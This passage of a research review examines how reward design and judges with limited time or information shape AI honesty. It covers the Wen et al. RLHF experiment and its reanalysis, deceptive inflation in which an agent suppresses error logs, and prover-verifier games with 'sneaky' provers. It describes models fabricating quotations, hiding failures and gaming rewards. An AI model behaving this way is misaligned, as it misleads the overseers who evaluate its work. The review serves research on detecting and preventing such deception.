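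The checker helps only close to the threshold. All the two-step runs at 0.80 collapsed, with or without the checker, but one of the two checked runs at 0.93 survived. Bottman and Oblomkov recorded a prediction for puzzles with three-step proofs at 0.92 before seeing the results. They gave each checked run a 4 to 13 per cent chance of surviving and expected every lottery run to collapse. None of the three checked runs survived, but they ended between 20 and 47 per cent honest, while the three lottery runs ended near zero.

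A judge who accepts about the right share of certificates without checking them would act like the lottery. The average payment would look right, but the model would have no reason to produce valid certificates.

### The pull from correct programs

The condition *pr*/*b* > 1 covers only buggy functions. Training also includes correct functions, for which "correct" is the right answer. Updates that make that answer more likely on correct functions also make it more likely on buggy ones, because the model's tendency to give it is partly shared between them.

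To include this effect, Bottman and Oblomkov give each function a weight of *h*(1 − *h*), where *h* is the probability that the model calls it buggy. The weight is largest when the model gives each answer half the time and zero when it always gives the same one, since a group of identical verdicts provides no comparison between them. The average change in the model's verdict on a buggy function is then proportional to

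*W*ₜ(*p̃r* − *b*) − *sW*ₒ*c*.

A positive value makes "buggy" more likely. The symbols mean:

- *W*ₜ and *W*ₒ are the total weights of the buggy and the correct functions.
- *p̃* is the success rate on buggy functions, counting each function according to its weight.
- *c* is how much less "buggy" earns than "correct" on a correct function. On the code task it equals *b*.
- *s* is how strongly an update on a correct function changes the verdict on a buggy one, compared with an update on another buggy function.

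Honesty therefore rises only if

*p̃r*/*b* > 1 + *κ*, where *κ* = *sW*ₒ*c*/(*W*ₜ*b*).

For the first code model, *s* was 0.89 and the correct functions had 1.04 times the weight of the buggy ones, so *κ* was about 0.92. The weighted success rate was 0.67, lower than the ordinary rate of 0.735. In terms of the ordinary rate, honesty therefore rose from the first step only if *pr*/*b* exceeded about 2.1.

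The pull weakens during training because, once the model almost always gives the right answer on correct functions, their weight falls towards zero and *κ* falls with it. A run that starts between 1 and about 2.1 should therefore lose honesty at first and then regain it, as long as some attempts survive. This happened at 1.25, where the model called 66 per cent of buggy functions buggy at the start, 0 per cent by step 30 and 39 per cent by step 100. A developer who stopped at step 30 would have concluded that the reward produces only bluffs.

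Before training, this model classified 66 per cent of buggy functions as buggy and 80 per cent of correct functions as correct.

| *pr*/*b* | Functions in training | Buggy functions called buggy, step 10 | Buggy functions called buggy, end | Correct functions called correct, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Buggy and correct | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | Buggy and correct | 26% | 39% | 97% |
| 2 | Buggy and correct | 51% | 74% | 79% |
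| 3 | Buggy and correct | 87% | 93% | 45% |
| 1.25 | Buggy only | 92% | 100% | 0% |

The run in the last row lasted 30 steps and the others 100. Removing the correct functions eliminated the early fall in honesty, as the formula predicted, but the model learned to call every function buggy. Its perfect score on buggy functions therefore doesn't show whether it could tell them apart from correct ones.

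Very large rewards for counterexamples had a similar effect. Updates on buggy functions also make "buggy" more likely on correct functions, and above a certain reward this outweighs what the model learns from the correct functions. Bottman and Oblomkov calculated that this would happen at a *pr*/*b* of about 2.2 for both code models. At 2, both models labelled correct functions correct about as often after training as before. At 3, the first did so only 45 per cent of the time, down from 80, and the second 52 per cent, down from 74.

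On code, this leaves almost no reward at which honesty rises from the start without false bug reports also becoming more common. Each model had only one run at a reward of 2 and one at 3, so the results are consistent with a ceiling between those values but don't show that it is 2.2. The ceiling also depends on the task. For the two-step Datalog puzzles, the calculated ceiling was near 4, and no run used a reward that high.

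### Paying generously, then cutting the payment

If training raises the success rate and weakens the influence of the other items, a trained model should stay honest at a reward that would make an untrained model bluff. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore propose starting with a large reward for certificates and reducing it later.

On the two-step puzzles, they trained a model for 100 steps at *pr*/*b* = 3, then cut the reward *r* to a level that would give a ratio of 0.95 at the original success rate of 0.77. The success rate had by then risen to 0.87, so the actual ratio was 1.06. The model stayed between 89 and 99 per cent honest for another 100 steps, whereas honesty fell far in the runs that started at the lower reward.

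The schedule made more difference on the three-step puzzles. There the generous phase rewarded only valid certificates, and it raised the success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. Bottman and Oblomkov then switched to a reward that gave a ratio of 0.92 at the old success rate and 1.07 at the new one. In three runs, honesty was at least 67 per cent at every evaluation and ended between 78 and 82 per cent. In three other runs that used this reward from the start, honesty fell to between 4 and 15 per cent and ended between 20 and 47 per cent. However, all three successful runs started from the same model from the generous phase, so they don't show how reliably that phase works.

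They advise cutting the reward only as far as the model's current success rate allows while keeping *pr*/*b* above 1. This may be stricter than necessary. When they used the lottery in the generous phase on the two-step puzzles, the success rate didn't rise, and the later cut lowered the ratio to 0.93. Honesty fell to 29 per cent under the checker but recovered to 83 per cent by step 100.

Bottman and Oblomkov also tested whether the collapsed models could still tell derivable puzzles from underivable ones. Before training, they fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether a goal is derivable. In ten collapsed models on the two-step puzzles, the same probe still ranked a random derivable puzzle above a random underivable one 92 to 99 per cent of the time, so training had changed the models' answers much more than the information inside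 them.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

In the models so far, a judge with enough time could have found the error. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies RLHF with a judge who doesn't see everything that affects the quality of the work. The judge sees a record such as a log file, forms a belief about what probably happened, and prefers the record with the higher expected value. Ordinary RLHF treats these preferences as if the judge had seen everything. It therefore trains the model to maximise how good its behaviour looks to the judge, provided that comparisons are unlimited and the same events always produce the same record.

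In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs them. Installing the drivers earns a reward of 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10 and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also run the installation with error messages switched off, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. A hidden failure subtracts 6 instead of 5 because the user dislikes having failures hidden.

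If the log mentions only the drivers, the agent may have stopped there, for a total of 1, or hidden a failed installation, for a total of −5. Suppose the user considers these equally likely and so values the log at −2. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the agent's options compare as follows:

| Behaviour | True average value | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
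| Try CUDA and show any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Showing errors is the best behaviour, but RLHF selects a policy that hides them. A visible failure has a total value of −4, while the log the user sees when a failure is hidden appears to be worth −2. With these payoffs, hiding errors looks better unless the user thinks there is more than a five in six chance that such a log conceals a failure.

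Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They measure how much the judge overestimates each outcome, counting zero where there is no overestimate, and average this over everything the agent does. Behaviour shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference behaviour if it both looks better to the judge and has a higher average overestimate. In the example, the user values a hidden failure at −2 when it is worth −5. This overestimate of 3 occurs half the time, so the average is 1.5, compared with zero when the agent shows its errors. The definition doesn't require the agent to intend to deceive anyone.

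When each answer is either right or wrong and a judge accepts or rejects it, the average overestimate is the share of all answers that are wrong but that the judge accepts. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts.

RLHF can also fail in the opposite way, which Lang and colleagues call overjustification. Compared with the reference behaviour, the agent performs worse, but the judge underestimates its performance by less. Suppose CUDA now installs only one time in ten, and the user is 90 per cent sure that a log mentioning only the drivers conceals a failure. Stopping after the drivers is worth 1, but looks to the user like −4.4. Trying CUDA with visible errors is worth −2.5 on average, and the user values it correctly, so RLHF selects attempting an installation that will probably fail. The user's extra suspicion prevents the agent from hiding errors, but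 it also penalises the agent for stopping when it should.

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever RLHF selects behaviour that isn't the best and the best behaviour isn't among those that look best. They assume that the same events always produce the same record. The proof uses an identity: average apparent value minus average true value equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. Moving from the best behaviour to the best-looking one raises the apparent value and lowers the true value. The gap between apparent and true value therefore grows, which requires a larger average overestimate, a smaller average underestimate, or both.

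The theorem doesn't establish how large the errors will be or how often they occur in practice. Its judge calculates expected values over everything that might have happened, which people can't do in complicated settings, and the paper's experiments used a simulated judge. The judge's beliefs also don't adjust to the agent's actual behaviour. If the judge reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how often the agent hid failures, the average apparent value would equal the average true value, and hiding failures would bring no advantage.

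A judge who lacks information rather than time may learn nothing by studying the same record for longer. In the checking-time formula, the chance of missing an error falls towards zero as the judge keeps looking. But the log of a hidden CUDA failure is identical to the log of an agent that stopped after the drivers, so even an expert with a week to study it couldn't tell which had happened. The judge needs another observation, such as the suppressed error messages or a direct test of whether CUDA works. If the errors were somewhere in a log of several thousand lines, more time would help. A judge may lack both time and information, and the dispute over Wen and colleagues' 2024 experiment is partly about missing story text.

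Telling the training algorithm what the judge can see helps only in some cases. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations, giving the algorithm the simulated judge's exact beliefs. Ordinary RLHF failed in all four, and the corrected version found the best behaviour in three, though they attribute one of these to luck. In the example where CUDA installs half the time, the agent trained with the corrected version still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the user's choices don't show how much worse one is than the other. A learned reward could therefore assign an arbitrarily high value to successes with error messages switched off and still match every choice the user made.

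## The 2024 experiment on RLHF and misled human judges, and its reanalysis

Researchers disagree about what this experiment shows. Wen and colleagues trained language models with RLHF and found that people then accepted many more of the models' wrong answers, even though the models had become no more accurate. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had withheld most of the text the models needed to answer one set of questions. When they supplied it in one of the three settings, training made the model much more accurate. They did not repeat the tests with human judges. (ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, published the original paper in 2025 and the reanalysis on its blog track in 2026.)

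Wen and colleagues call the effect U-Sophistry, short for unintended sophistry. Training makes a model's wrong outputs more convincing to people, although the developers did nothing to encourage this. The effect exploits human judgment as well as the training reward. They contrast it with I-Sophistry, which researchers induce on purpose. In earlier studies of I-Sophistry, researchers told models to deceive their readers, trained them to write insecure code when a trigger appeared, or used rewards designed to be easy to exploit. Wen and colleagues claimed that their result came from standard training practice, and most of the dispute concerns that claim.

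### The tasks, the training and the judges

One task used reading-comprehension questions from QuALITY, whose passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each question, Wen and colleagues kept two of the four options: the correct answer and the most popular wrong one. The model had to choose an option and argue for it. The other task used programming problems from APPS. A program counted as correct only if it passed every official test for its problem.

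Both starting models had about 7 billion parameters. For QuALITY, Wen and colleagues first trained Llama-2-7B to imitate 531 examples of answers with arguments. For APPS, they trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B on 2,148 problems with correct solutions. They then applied PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with one of three training rewards:

- A task-specific reward model for QuALITY learned from 8,525 human verdicts on answers and arguments.
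- A general reward model for QuALITY learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where people send a prompt to two models and pick the better response.
- For APPS, a program earned 1 if it passed the two simplest official tests and 0 otherwise.

The two simple tests imitated how the evaluators checked programs. Passing them had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. Passing all the official tests had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts.

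Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the QuALITY answers. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. Wen and colleagues had hired 45 people for the QuALITY task and 20 for the programming task. After a trial round of ten items, they dismissed those who were careless, agreed blindly with the model or seemed to be submitting ChatGPT's verdicts.

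Evaluators had three minutes to judge a QuALITY answer, with the passage available. Most people need about 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token passage, so the evaluators had to skim or search it. They had ten minutes to judge a program and could write and run their own tests. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and nobody judged the same question twice.

Wen and colleagues paid evaluators $3 for a correct verdict on a QuALITY answer and $1.50 for a wrong one. For programs, a verdict at full confidence earned $9 if correct and $1 if wrong, a verdict at 75 per cent confidence earned $4 if correct and $2 if wrong, and "unsure" earned $2. An evaluator with no idea whether a program worked would earn $5 on average by guessing at full confidence, but only $2 by answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues chose these payments to discourage "unsure" verdicts, and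 they warn against reading the stated confidence as a probability. They counted an output as approved only if the evaluator was more than 50 per cent confident in it, so "unsure" counted as a rejection.

### What the evaluators accepted

Each comparison used 250 questions. RLHF barely changed how often the models were right. With the general reward model, for example, correctness fell by 1.8 points. But the evaluators approved more outputs and made more mistakes in all three settings.

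| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Error rate before RLHF | Error rate after | False positive rate before RLHF | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

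The error rate is the share of all outputs that the evaluators judged wrongly. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. Since each QuALITY question had two options, the model argued for the same wrong option both times. The increases on QuALITY therefore measure how much more convincing its arguments became, separately from any change in its answers.

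This comparison used about 100 questions in each setting. If each output received one independent verdict, the margin of error on each increase is about 13 points. The increases of 18 to 24 points are larger than this margin, but their exact size is uncertain.

In the task-specific setting, the evaluators' error rate rose by 15.6 percentage points, but their approval rate rose by only 6.0. Accepting another wrong answer raises both rates, whereas rejecting another correct answer raises the error rate and lowers approval. If correctness stayed the same, accepted wrong answers must have risen by 10.8 percentage points as a share of all outputs, and rejected correct answers by 4.8. Training with this reward therefore seems to have made correct answers look worse as well as wrong ones look better. In the other two settings, nearly all the extra errors came from accepting wrong outputs.

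To check whether a few gullible evaluators could have produced this result, Wen and colleagues compared each person's error rate before and after RLHF. The rate rose for 71 per cent of evaluators in the task-specific setting, 76 per cent in the general one and 90 per cent in programming. The *p*-values, which give the chance of an average change at least this large if RLHF had no effect, were 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. The programming result is close to the conventional threshold of 0.05 and is based on ten evaluators. The tests account for variation between evaluators, so they don't show whether a second training run would produce an equally convincing model.

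The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's outputs. On QuALITY they used the full three minutes for both versions of the model. On APPS they spent 558 seconds on a program from the trained model, compared with 540 before training, and wrote slightly more tests with more varied inputs.

In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness and had evaluators judge outputs for 160 of the 250 questions. The models became more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. On programs, the evaluators also became more confident and better calibrated. On QuALITY, they often chose "unsure", because the reward depended only on the chosen option and did not reward better arguments. The control suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning alone, caused the larger rise in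 false positives.

### How wrong outputs became harder to fault

Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong QuALITY answers often contradicted themselves. In one case it started by defending option A and ended by defending option B, and the evaluator noticed. After RLHF, the model argued consistently for one answer. It also got better at inventing evidence. One question asked what redirecting funds towards open-access journals would do, and both versions of the model wrongly answered that publishers would have more money. The original model wrote vaguely about savings, while the trained model presented quotations with precise estimates of the benefits to the British and Australian economies, which Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated. An evaluator cited these statistics as a reason to agree, although benefits to a national economy wouldn't show that publishers receive more money.

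Some answers had flaws in their reasoning. Another question asked how "hybrid" open-access journals differ from fully open ones. The starting model described hybrid journals as a mix of "gold" and "green" open access, then chose the option that they use green practices. An evaluator saw that the explanation didn't support the choice. The trained model chose the same wrong option, but each statement in its explanation seemed to follow from the last. One step was invalid, but the evaluator found the logic reasonable.

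On APPS, wrong programs from the model before RLHF typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After RLHF, the model's wrong programs often passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests, which the model had never seen. In one example, the program from after RLHF passed all the evaluator's tests and the one from before did not, even though the earlier program passed more of the official tests (58.3 per cent, compared with 26.8 per cent).

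The later programs were also harder to read. In the same example, the earlier program put its main decision in a short separate function, where the evaluator could find the mistake. The later program used nested loops and conditions, so the evaluator relied on tests. Among the incorrect programs, those from the trained model had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity, a measure of the number of separate paths through a program.

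The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first. In one problem, the program had to determine whether a cinema clerk could give change to everyone in a queue. The starting model's program checked the two previous customers without first confirming that there were any, and the evaluator spotted this immediately. The trained model's program avoided that mistake and passed five tests, but was still wrong.

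Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong outputs with a probe of the model's internal activity. A similar probe detects insecure code from "sleeper agents", models trained to write such code when a trigger is present, with a score of 99.3 out of 100, where 50 is chance. On the RLHF-trained model, even an improved version scored little better than chance. Wen and colleagues conclude that methods that detect intended deception may not detect the unintended kind. A simpler explanation may be that a model that writes a faulty program by mistake contains no information that the program is faulty. A sleeper agent, by contrast, behaves differently when the trigger is present, so its internal activity contains a difference that a probe can detect.

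### What the training code left out

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to extend the experiment to feedback from AI judges. They ran the original code on QuALITY with the general reward model and, as in the original experiment, the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But each of their trained models gave the same letter, A or B, in about 98 per cent of its answers. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5 per cent of the time.

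The code had cut the stories off at 482 tokens, about a tenth of an average passage, although Llama-2-7B can take in 4,096. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the full and cut versions of each story and asked whether the cut version contained enough to answer the question. It judged the text insufficient for 88.6 per cent of the training examples and 86.4 per cent of the validation examples, which the developers hold back for testing. To check GPT-4o's reliability, they also had it answer the questions from the full stories, and it was right 95 and 92 per cent of the time, respectively.

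A model that correctly answered every validation question whose passage included enough of the story, and guessed on the rest, would score about 57 per cent. The real ceiling may be somewhat higher, because GPT-4o classified questions by whether the shortened story settled the answer unambiguously, and a passage that doesn't settle it may still make one option more likely. The QuALITY control trained on true correctness improved, presumably with the same short passages, so some learning was possible.

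The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two options and the model's answer with its argument, but none of the story, so they could not tell real quotations from invented ones or accurate accounts of the plot from false ones. The answering model had little chance of finding the right answer and no reliable reward for giving it, so its main way to raise its reward was to improve its arguments.

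Chandna and colleagues say that the paper mentions neither the cuts nor the missing story. This is slightly too strong for the missing story, because an appendix table lists the task-specific reward model's inputs without the story. However, the table also omits the story from the answering model's inputs, although the code gave that model the story's opening. A reader could easily have taken both omissions for shorthand, and the main text explains neither.

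For the APPS task, the code also cut problem descriptions to 384 tokens, which removed part of roughly a third of them. It limited programs to 384 tokens as well, and Chandna and colleagues suggest that this may have encouraged dense programs, which are harder to read.

### The repaired run and the ablation

To test whether the missing text mattered, Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both the answering model and the general reward model. The stories were too long for Llama-2-7B, so the researchers switched to Llama-3.1-8B, which can take in 128,000 tokens. They also changed the prompts to require the answering model to reason before choosing an option and to instruct the reward model to judge whether the answer was correct. The new prompts also used a quotation check, which marks a quotation as verified if it matches the story word for word.

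Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52 to about 50 per cent. A training curve in the appendix to the reanalysis starts at 36 per cent, well below chance on a question with two options, and ends at 70. The low start may be due to answers that ran out of space before naming an option, which became more common early in training. If so, part of the rise on that curve came from the model learning to finish its answers. The final score of about 70 per cent is still far above chance, and the model had stopped strongly favouring one letter.

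Chandna and colleagues also ran an ablation, an experiment that undoes part of a change to find out what that part did. They kept Llama 3.1 and the new prompts, but cut the answering model's stories again and withheld them from the reward model.

| Run | Answering model | Prompts | Story for the answering model | Story for the reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Llama-2-7B | Original | Opening only | None | About 52% to about 50% |
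| Repaired | Llama-3.1-8B | New | Full | Full | 49% to 72% |
| Ablation | Llama-3.1-8B | New | Opening only | None | Ended near 50% |

The improvement may have come from making arguments easier to check. Once the reward model was given the story, it could compare an argument with the text, so correct answers could start to receive higher rewards than answers that only sounded right. The difference of about 20 points between the repaired run and the ablation fits this explanation, because those runs used the same model and prompts.

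But the repair also made correct answers much easier to produce. In the checking-time formula, giving the story to the reward model lowers *T*, the time needed to find an error, while giving it to the answering model raises *p*, the chance that an honest attempt succeeds. Both changes favour honesty, and Chandna and colleagues made them together. They could separate the effects by giving the full story to the answering model alone. If accuracy still rose to about 70 per cent, the improvement did not depend on faster checking.

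In the ablation, Chandna and colleagues withheld the story from the reward model again, and accuracy did not fall. It should have fallen if the difficulty of checking answers had caused the drop in the original experiment. They define reward hacking in these runs as a rising reward with falling accuracy. By that definition, the new model and prompts were enough to remove the hacking, even though the reward model still could not check an answer against the story. They did not test the new model and the new prompts separately.

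In their summary, they nevertheless attribute the hacking "entirely" to the missing information, but the ablation contradicts this. Elsewhere they draw a more cautious conclusion. If changing the model removed the hacking, the original result may not apply to other models. If changing the prompts removed it, the result depends on details that a more realistic experiment would change.

However, neither experiment's result depends on a large fall in accuracy. The original fall of about 2 points is too small to distinguish from no change with 250 questions. Reward hacking in the wider sense defined earlier doesn't require accuracy to fall, and the ablation fits that definition because its reward rose while its accuracy ended near chance. Wen and colleagues likewise predicted that human approval would rise out of proportion to correctness, not that correctness would fall. The ablation's arguments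 may have become more convincing to people, but no human judges evaluated them.

### The original authors' reply

The December 2025 version of Chandna and colleagues' reanalysis includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They describe the experiment as a "model organism", a system that researchers build with a particular flaw to study its effects. They say the weak reward models were deliberate, but the deception of human judges was not. Wen and colleagues had not told the models to deceive anyone, trained them on deceptive examples or written a reward for deception. They argue that an exploitable reward doesn't make every resulting behaviour intentional, since developers use exploitable rewards all the time.

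This is a reasonable defence of the word "unintended", but a weaker one of the claim about standard practice. The original paper contrasts its "standard, innocuous practices" with studies that used rewards designed to be hacked, and does not present its reward models as deliberately flawed. One reader of the reanalysis said that he had not understood the experiment as a model organism, and that the papers citing it had not described it as one either. He thought the evidence now supported only the claim that a faulty implementation of RLHF might produce a misleading model.

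Wen and colleagues also defend the two disputed choices as realistic. They say that popular reinforcement learning software often cuts long inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts even if the largest AI developers can. This may be true, but a developer who wants correct answers has a strong reason to avoid questions whose answers are in the missing text. Cutting the story also doesn't represent a weakness of human judges, because it affects the model that writes the answers.

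The researchers withheld the story from the reward model to imitate the position of people who don't have time to check every answer against a long article. Earlier debate studies on QuALITY also used judges who couldn't read the whole story, but Chandna and colleagues point out that those judges had other help, including a tool that verified quotations. The human evaluators in this experiment had three minutes and the passage, so they could search for a suspicious quotation, which a reward model without the passage can't do however long it runs.

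### What the human judgments still support

The reanalysis does not undermine the evidence from the evaluators. They had the full passage and a financial incentive to be accurate, and could not know which model they were judging. They accepted more wrong outputs after RLHF. On QuALITY, this was true even when the arguments from before and after RLHF supported the same wrong option. Whether the model could have found the right answer affects why it learned to write such arguments, but not how convincing people found them.

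The experiment shows that training against a judge that can't check an answer can produce outputs that also fool people who can check it a little. People immediately reject some of the outputs that exploit a reward model, but in this case the outputs that exploited the reward model also misled the evaluators.

The verdicts don't establish how often standard RLHF has this effect, or how large the effect is when the models have the information they need. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions. They doubt the experiment reveals much about the more common practice of training on hired annotators' judgments, and consider its effect sizes "likely significantly inflated".

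The repaired run doesn't supply a better estimate of the false positive rate, because accuracy alone can't show whether that rate changed. Suppose an evaluator judges 100 answers, half of them wrong, and accepts 70.2 per cent of the wrong ones, as in the general setting. That is about 35 accepted mistakes. At 72 per cent accuracy only 28 answers are wrong, so the same false positive rate would give about 20. The repair would then reduce the number of accepted mistakes without making any of them easier to detect. But the false positive rate might also have fallen, since the reward model could now penalise invented quotations, or risen, if the remaining mistakes were on the hardest questions.

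The programming result is more credible than the QuALITY results, mainly because its reward had access to what was being scored. Running a program on two inputs shows whether it handles those inputs, even if it reveals little about how the program handles others. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model. They thought the length limits might explain part of the effect but said they would be "somewhat surprised" if the limits explained most of it. Wen and colleagues' control model, trained on all the official tests, supports this judgment. If that run used the same limits, truncated descriptions and short programs should have misled evaluators there too, but the false positive rate rose much less.

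The programming experiment is a limited test of standard RLHF. It used no reward model trained on human judgments, and Wen and colleagues chose its reward after observing how people like their evaluators test programs. Such people write simple tests, and a model that learns to pass simple tests will tend to pass theirs. The result shows clearly what happens when the training reward and the human reviewer miss the same errors, but the design made that overlap larger than it might otherwise have been.

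Neither study varied how long people had to check. Wen and colleagues used a single time limit for each task, so their results don't show whether another ten minutes would have exposed most of the new errors and don't test Christiano's prediction about longer reviews. They acknowledge that they also didn't compare evaluators of different ability or try feedback more detailed than a verdict on correctness.

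The reanalysis also rests on limited evidence, because Chandna and colleagues retrained models in only one of the three settings. Each run took about three days on eight high-end processors. They argue that the task-specific reward model should have the same problem because it also never received the story, but they did not test this.

No one appears to have independently replicated the human study. The most informative replication would show evaluators wrong answers from the repaired run, the ablation, and the same model before training. This would measure whether training still makes arguments more convincing when the reward model can check them, which neither the original experiment nor the reanalysis did.

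## Other experiments on what human judges miss

The cut stories in Wen and colleagues' training code can't explain results from studies that used other code, models and tasks. Some of these studies changed a model's training and then asked people to judge its outputs, so they can show whether training makes errors harder to find. Others changed only the text people saw, or observed people using an existing model. These studies show which errors people accept, but not whether training would make those errors more common.

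### Training for correct answers alone

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems. In one run, they rewarded the model only for a correct final answer, which a program checked, so the model gained nothing by convincing anyone.

The model's accuracy rose substantially, but the reward depended only on the final answer. The model began to solve each problem in several ways within one response, and its solutions grew longer. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

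Kirchner and colleagues then measured legibility, meaning how easily a judge can follow and check an output. They gave 75 paid contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator, scratch paper or the internet. Each contractor saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each version of the model. They collected 15,983 judgments and excluded four contractors who did no better than chance.

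Before this training, the contractors could reliably tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Afterwards, they were slower and made nearly twice as many errors, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve.

These errors include correct solutions that the contractors rejected and wrong ones they accepted. If errors rose from 15 to 30 per 100 solutions, for example, all the extra errors could be rejections of correct but unreadable work. The scoring may also have inflated the increase. Kirchner and colleagues defined a correct solution as one with the right final answer, but told the contractors to judge the whole solution. A contractor who followed these instructions and rejected a muddled derivation that happened to end with the right number would have been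 marked wrong.

The result is therefore compatible with the smaller rise in false positives in Wen and colleagues' control experiment. It shows that solutions can become harder to check even when the reward is accurate, which is a different problem from rewarding convincing mistakes.

### Training against a small verifier

To keep solutions legible, Kirchner and colleagues trained the large model, which they call the prover, together with a much smaller verifier that scored its solutions. In most of their analysis the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in its initial training. They wanted the pair to have two properties:

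- Completeness: the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, including those from a prover of the same kind that is trying to fool it.

Perfect soundness would mean a false positive rate of zero even for outputs designed to get past the judge. Kirchner and colleagues aimed only to approximate this through repeated rounds of training.

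In each round, they trained a new verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from the provers of earlier rounds. They then trained a prover to write solutions that the verifier would accept, telling it at random to be either "helpful", which meant writing a correct solution, or "sneaky", which meant writing an incorrect one.

Each solution's reward depended on how its score compared with the average for other solutions to the same problem. A solution that scored 0.5 above the average received 0.5 if its correctness matched the prover's role and −0.5 if it didn't. Any solution at or below the average received −1. The sneaky solutions were then added to the next verifier's training data, so a trick that worked in one round was less likely to work in the next.

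A problem in OpenAI's summary shows how the sneaky solutions changed. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover worked out Shawna's age correctly but gave 5 × 9 as 36. By the third round, it multiplied by five at both steps and got 75. Each multiplication was right, so a judge could find the mistake only by comparing the solution with the question.

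The verifiers also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers to attack them, using three rewards. After the initial round, none of these provers learned to fool a verifier a hundredth of their size within 8,000 training steps. Two of the three kept fooling a smaller verifier, a thousandth of their size, until round 4.

The contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly from round to round. By the end, the prover solved many more problems than the starting model, and its solutions were equally legible. Its accuracy improved about half as much as it did with training for correctness alone, and Kirchner and colleagues call the lost half a "legibility tax". The starting model had learned from human-written derivations, so the method preserved the legibility of that style rather than improving it.

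When the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training was unstable and produced repetitive nonsense. When it was as large as the prover, it didn't become more robust over the rounds, and the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. They also suspected that a very small verifier can't check the solutions at all, and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself.

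Kirchner and colleagues had a pilot group judge the sneaky solutions too. The group's accuracy fell over the rounds, which suggests that mistakes selected to fool a small model also become harder for people to find. But the group had only ten people, who had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. The researchers warn that practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

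The same pilot included a prover rewarded only for the verifier's score, whether or not its solutions were correct. This is the closest of their experiments to ordinary RLHF. The contractors judged its solutions about equally well across three rounds. However, this compares provers that had all finished training against successive verifiers, not solutions from before and after training, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Wen and colleagues' result.

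All of this work used one set of fairly easy problems, and the method needs known answers to train the verifier. The size of the legibility tax may also depend on the prover having to solve the problem and explain the solution in the same text. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, separate these tasks by training a "translator" to rewrite a fixed solver model's solutions in a form that is easier to check.

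### Copying a style without the knowledge

A model can learn to sound right without any reward from a judge. In 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's outputs and claimed that the models nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested these claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online.

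About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which. They rated about 70 per cent of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Yet on tests of factual knowledge, programming and problem solving, the imitation models did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse.

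One pair of answers shows how this could happen. The question was how actor-critic methods in reinforcement learning improve on an older method, REINFORCE. Both models opened with an overview, listed the differences and ended with a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the imitation model's was completely wrong. For example, it described REINFORCE as using a separate critic for each action, although the newer methods added the critic.

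The 70 per cent figure isn't a false positive rate, because it includes ties and because the workers were choosing the answer they preferred, on different questions from those in the factual tests. Some of their approval was deserved, since the imitation models followed instructions much better than the base models. Even so, a developer who relied on these ratings would have greatly overestimated the models' knowledge. Training on about 6,000 examples resembling one of the factual tests did improve results on that test, so imitation could transfer knowledge when the examples covered it.

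### Changing the tone of an answer

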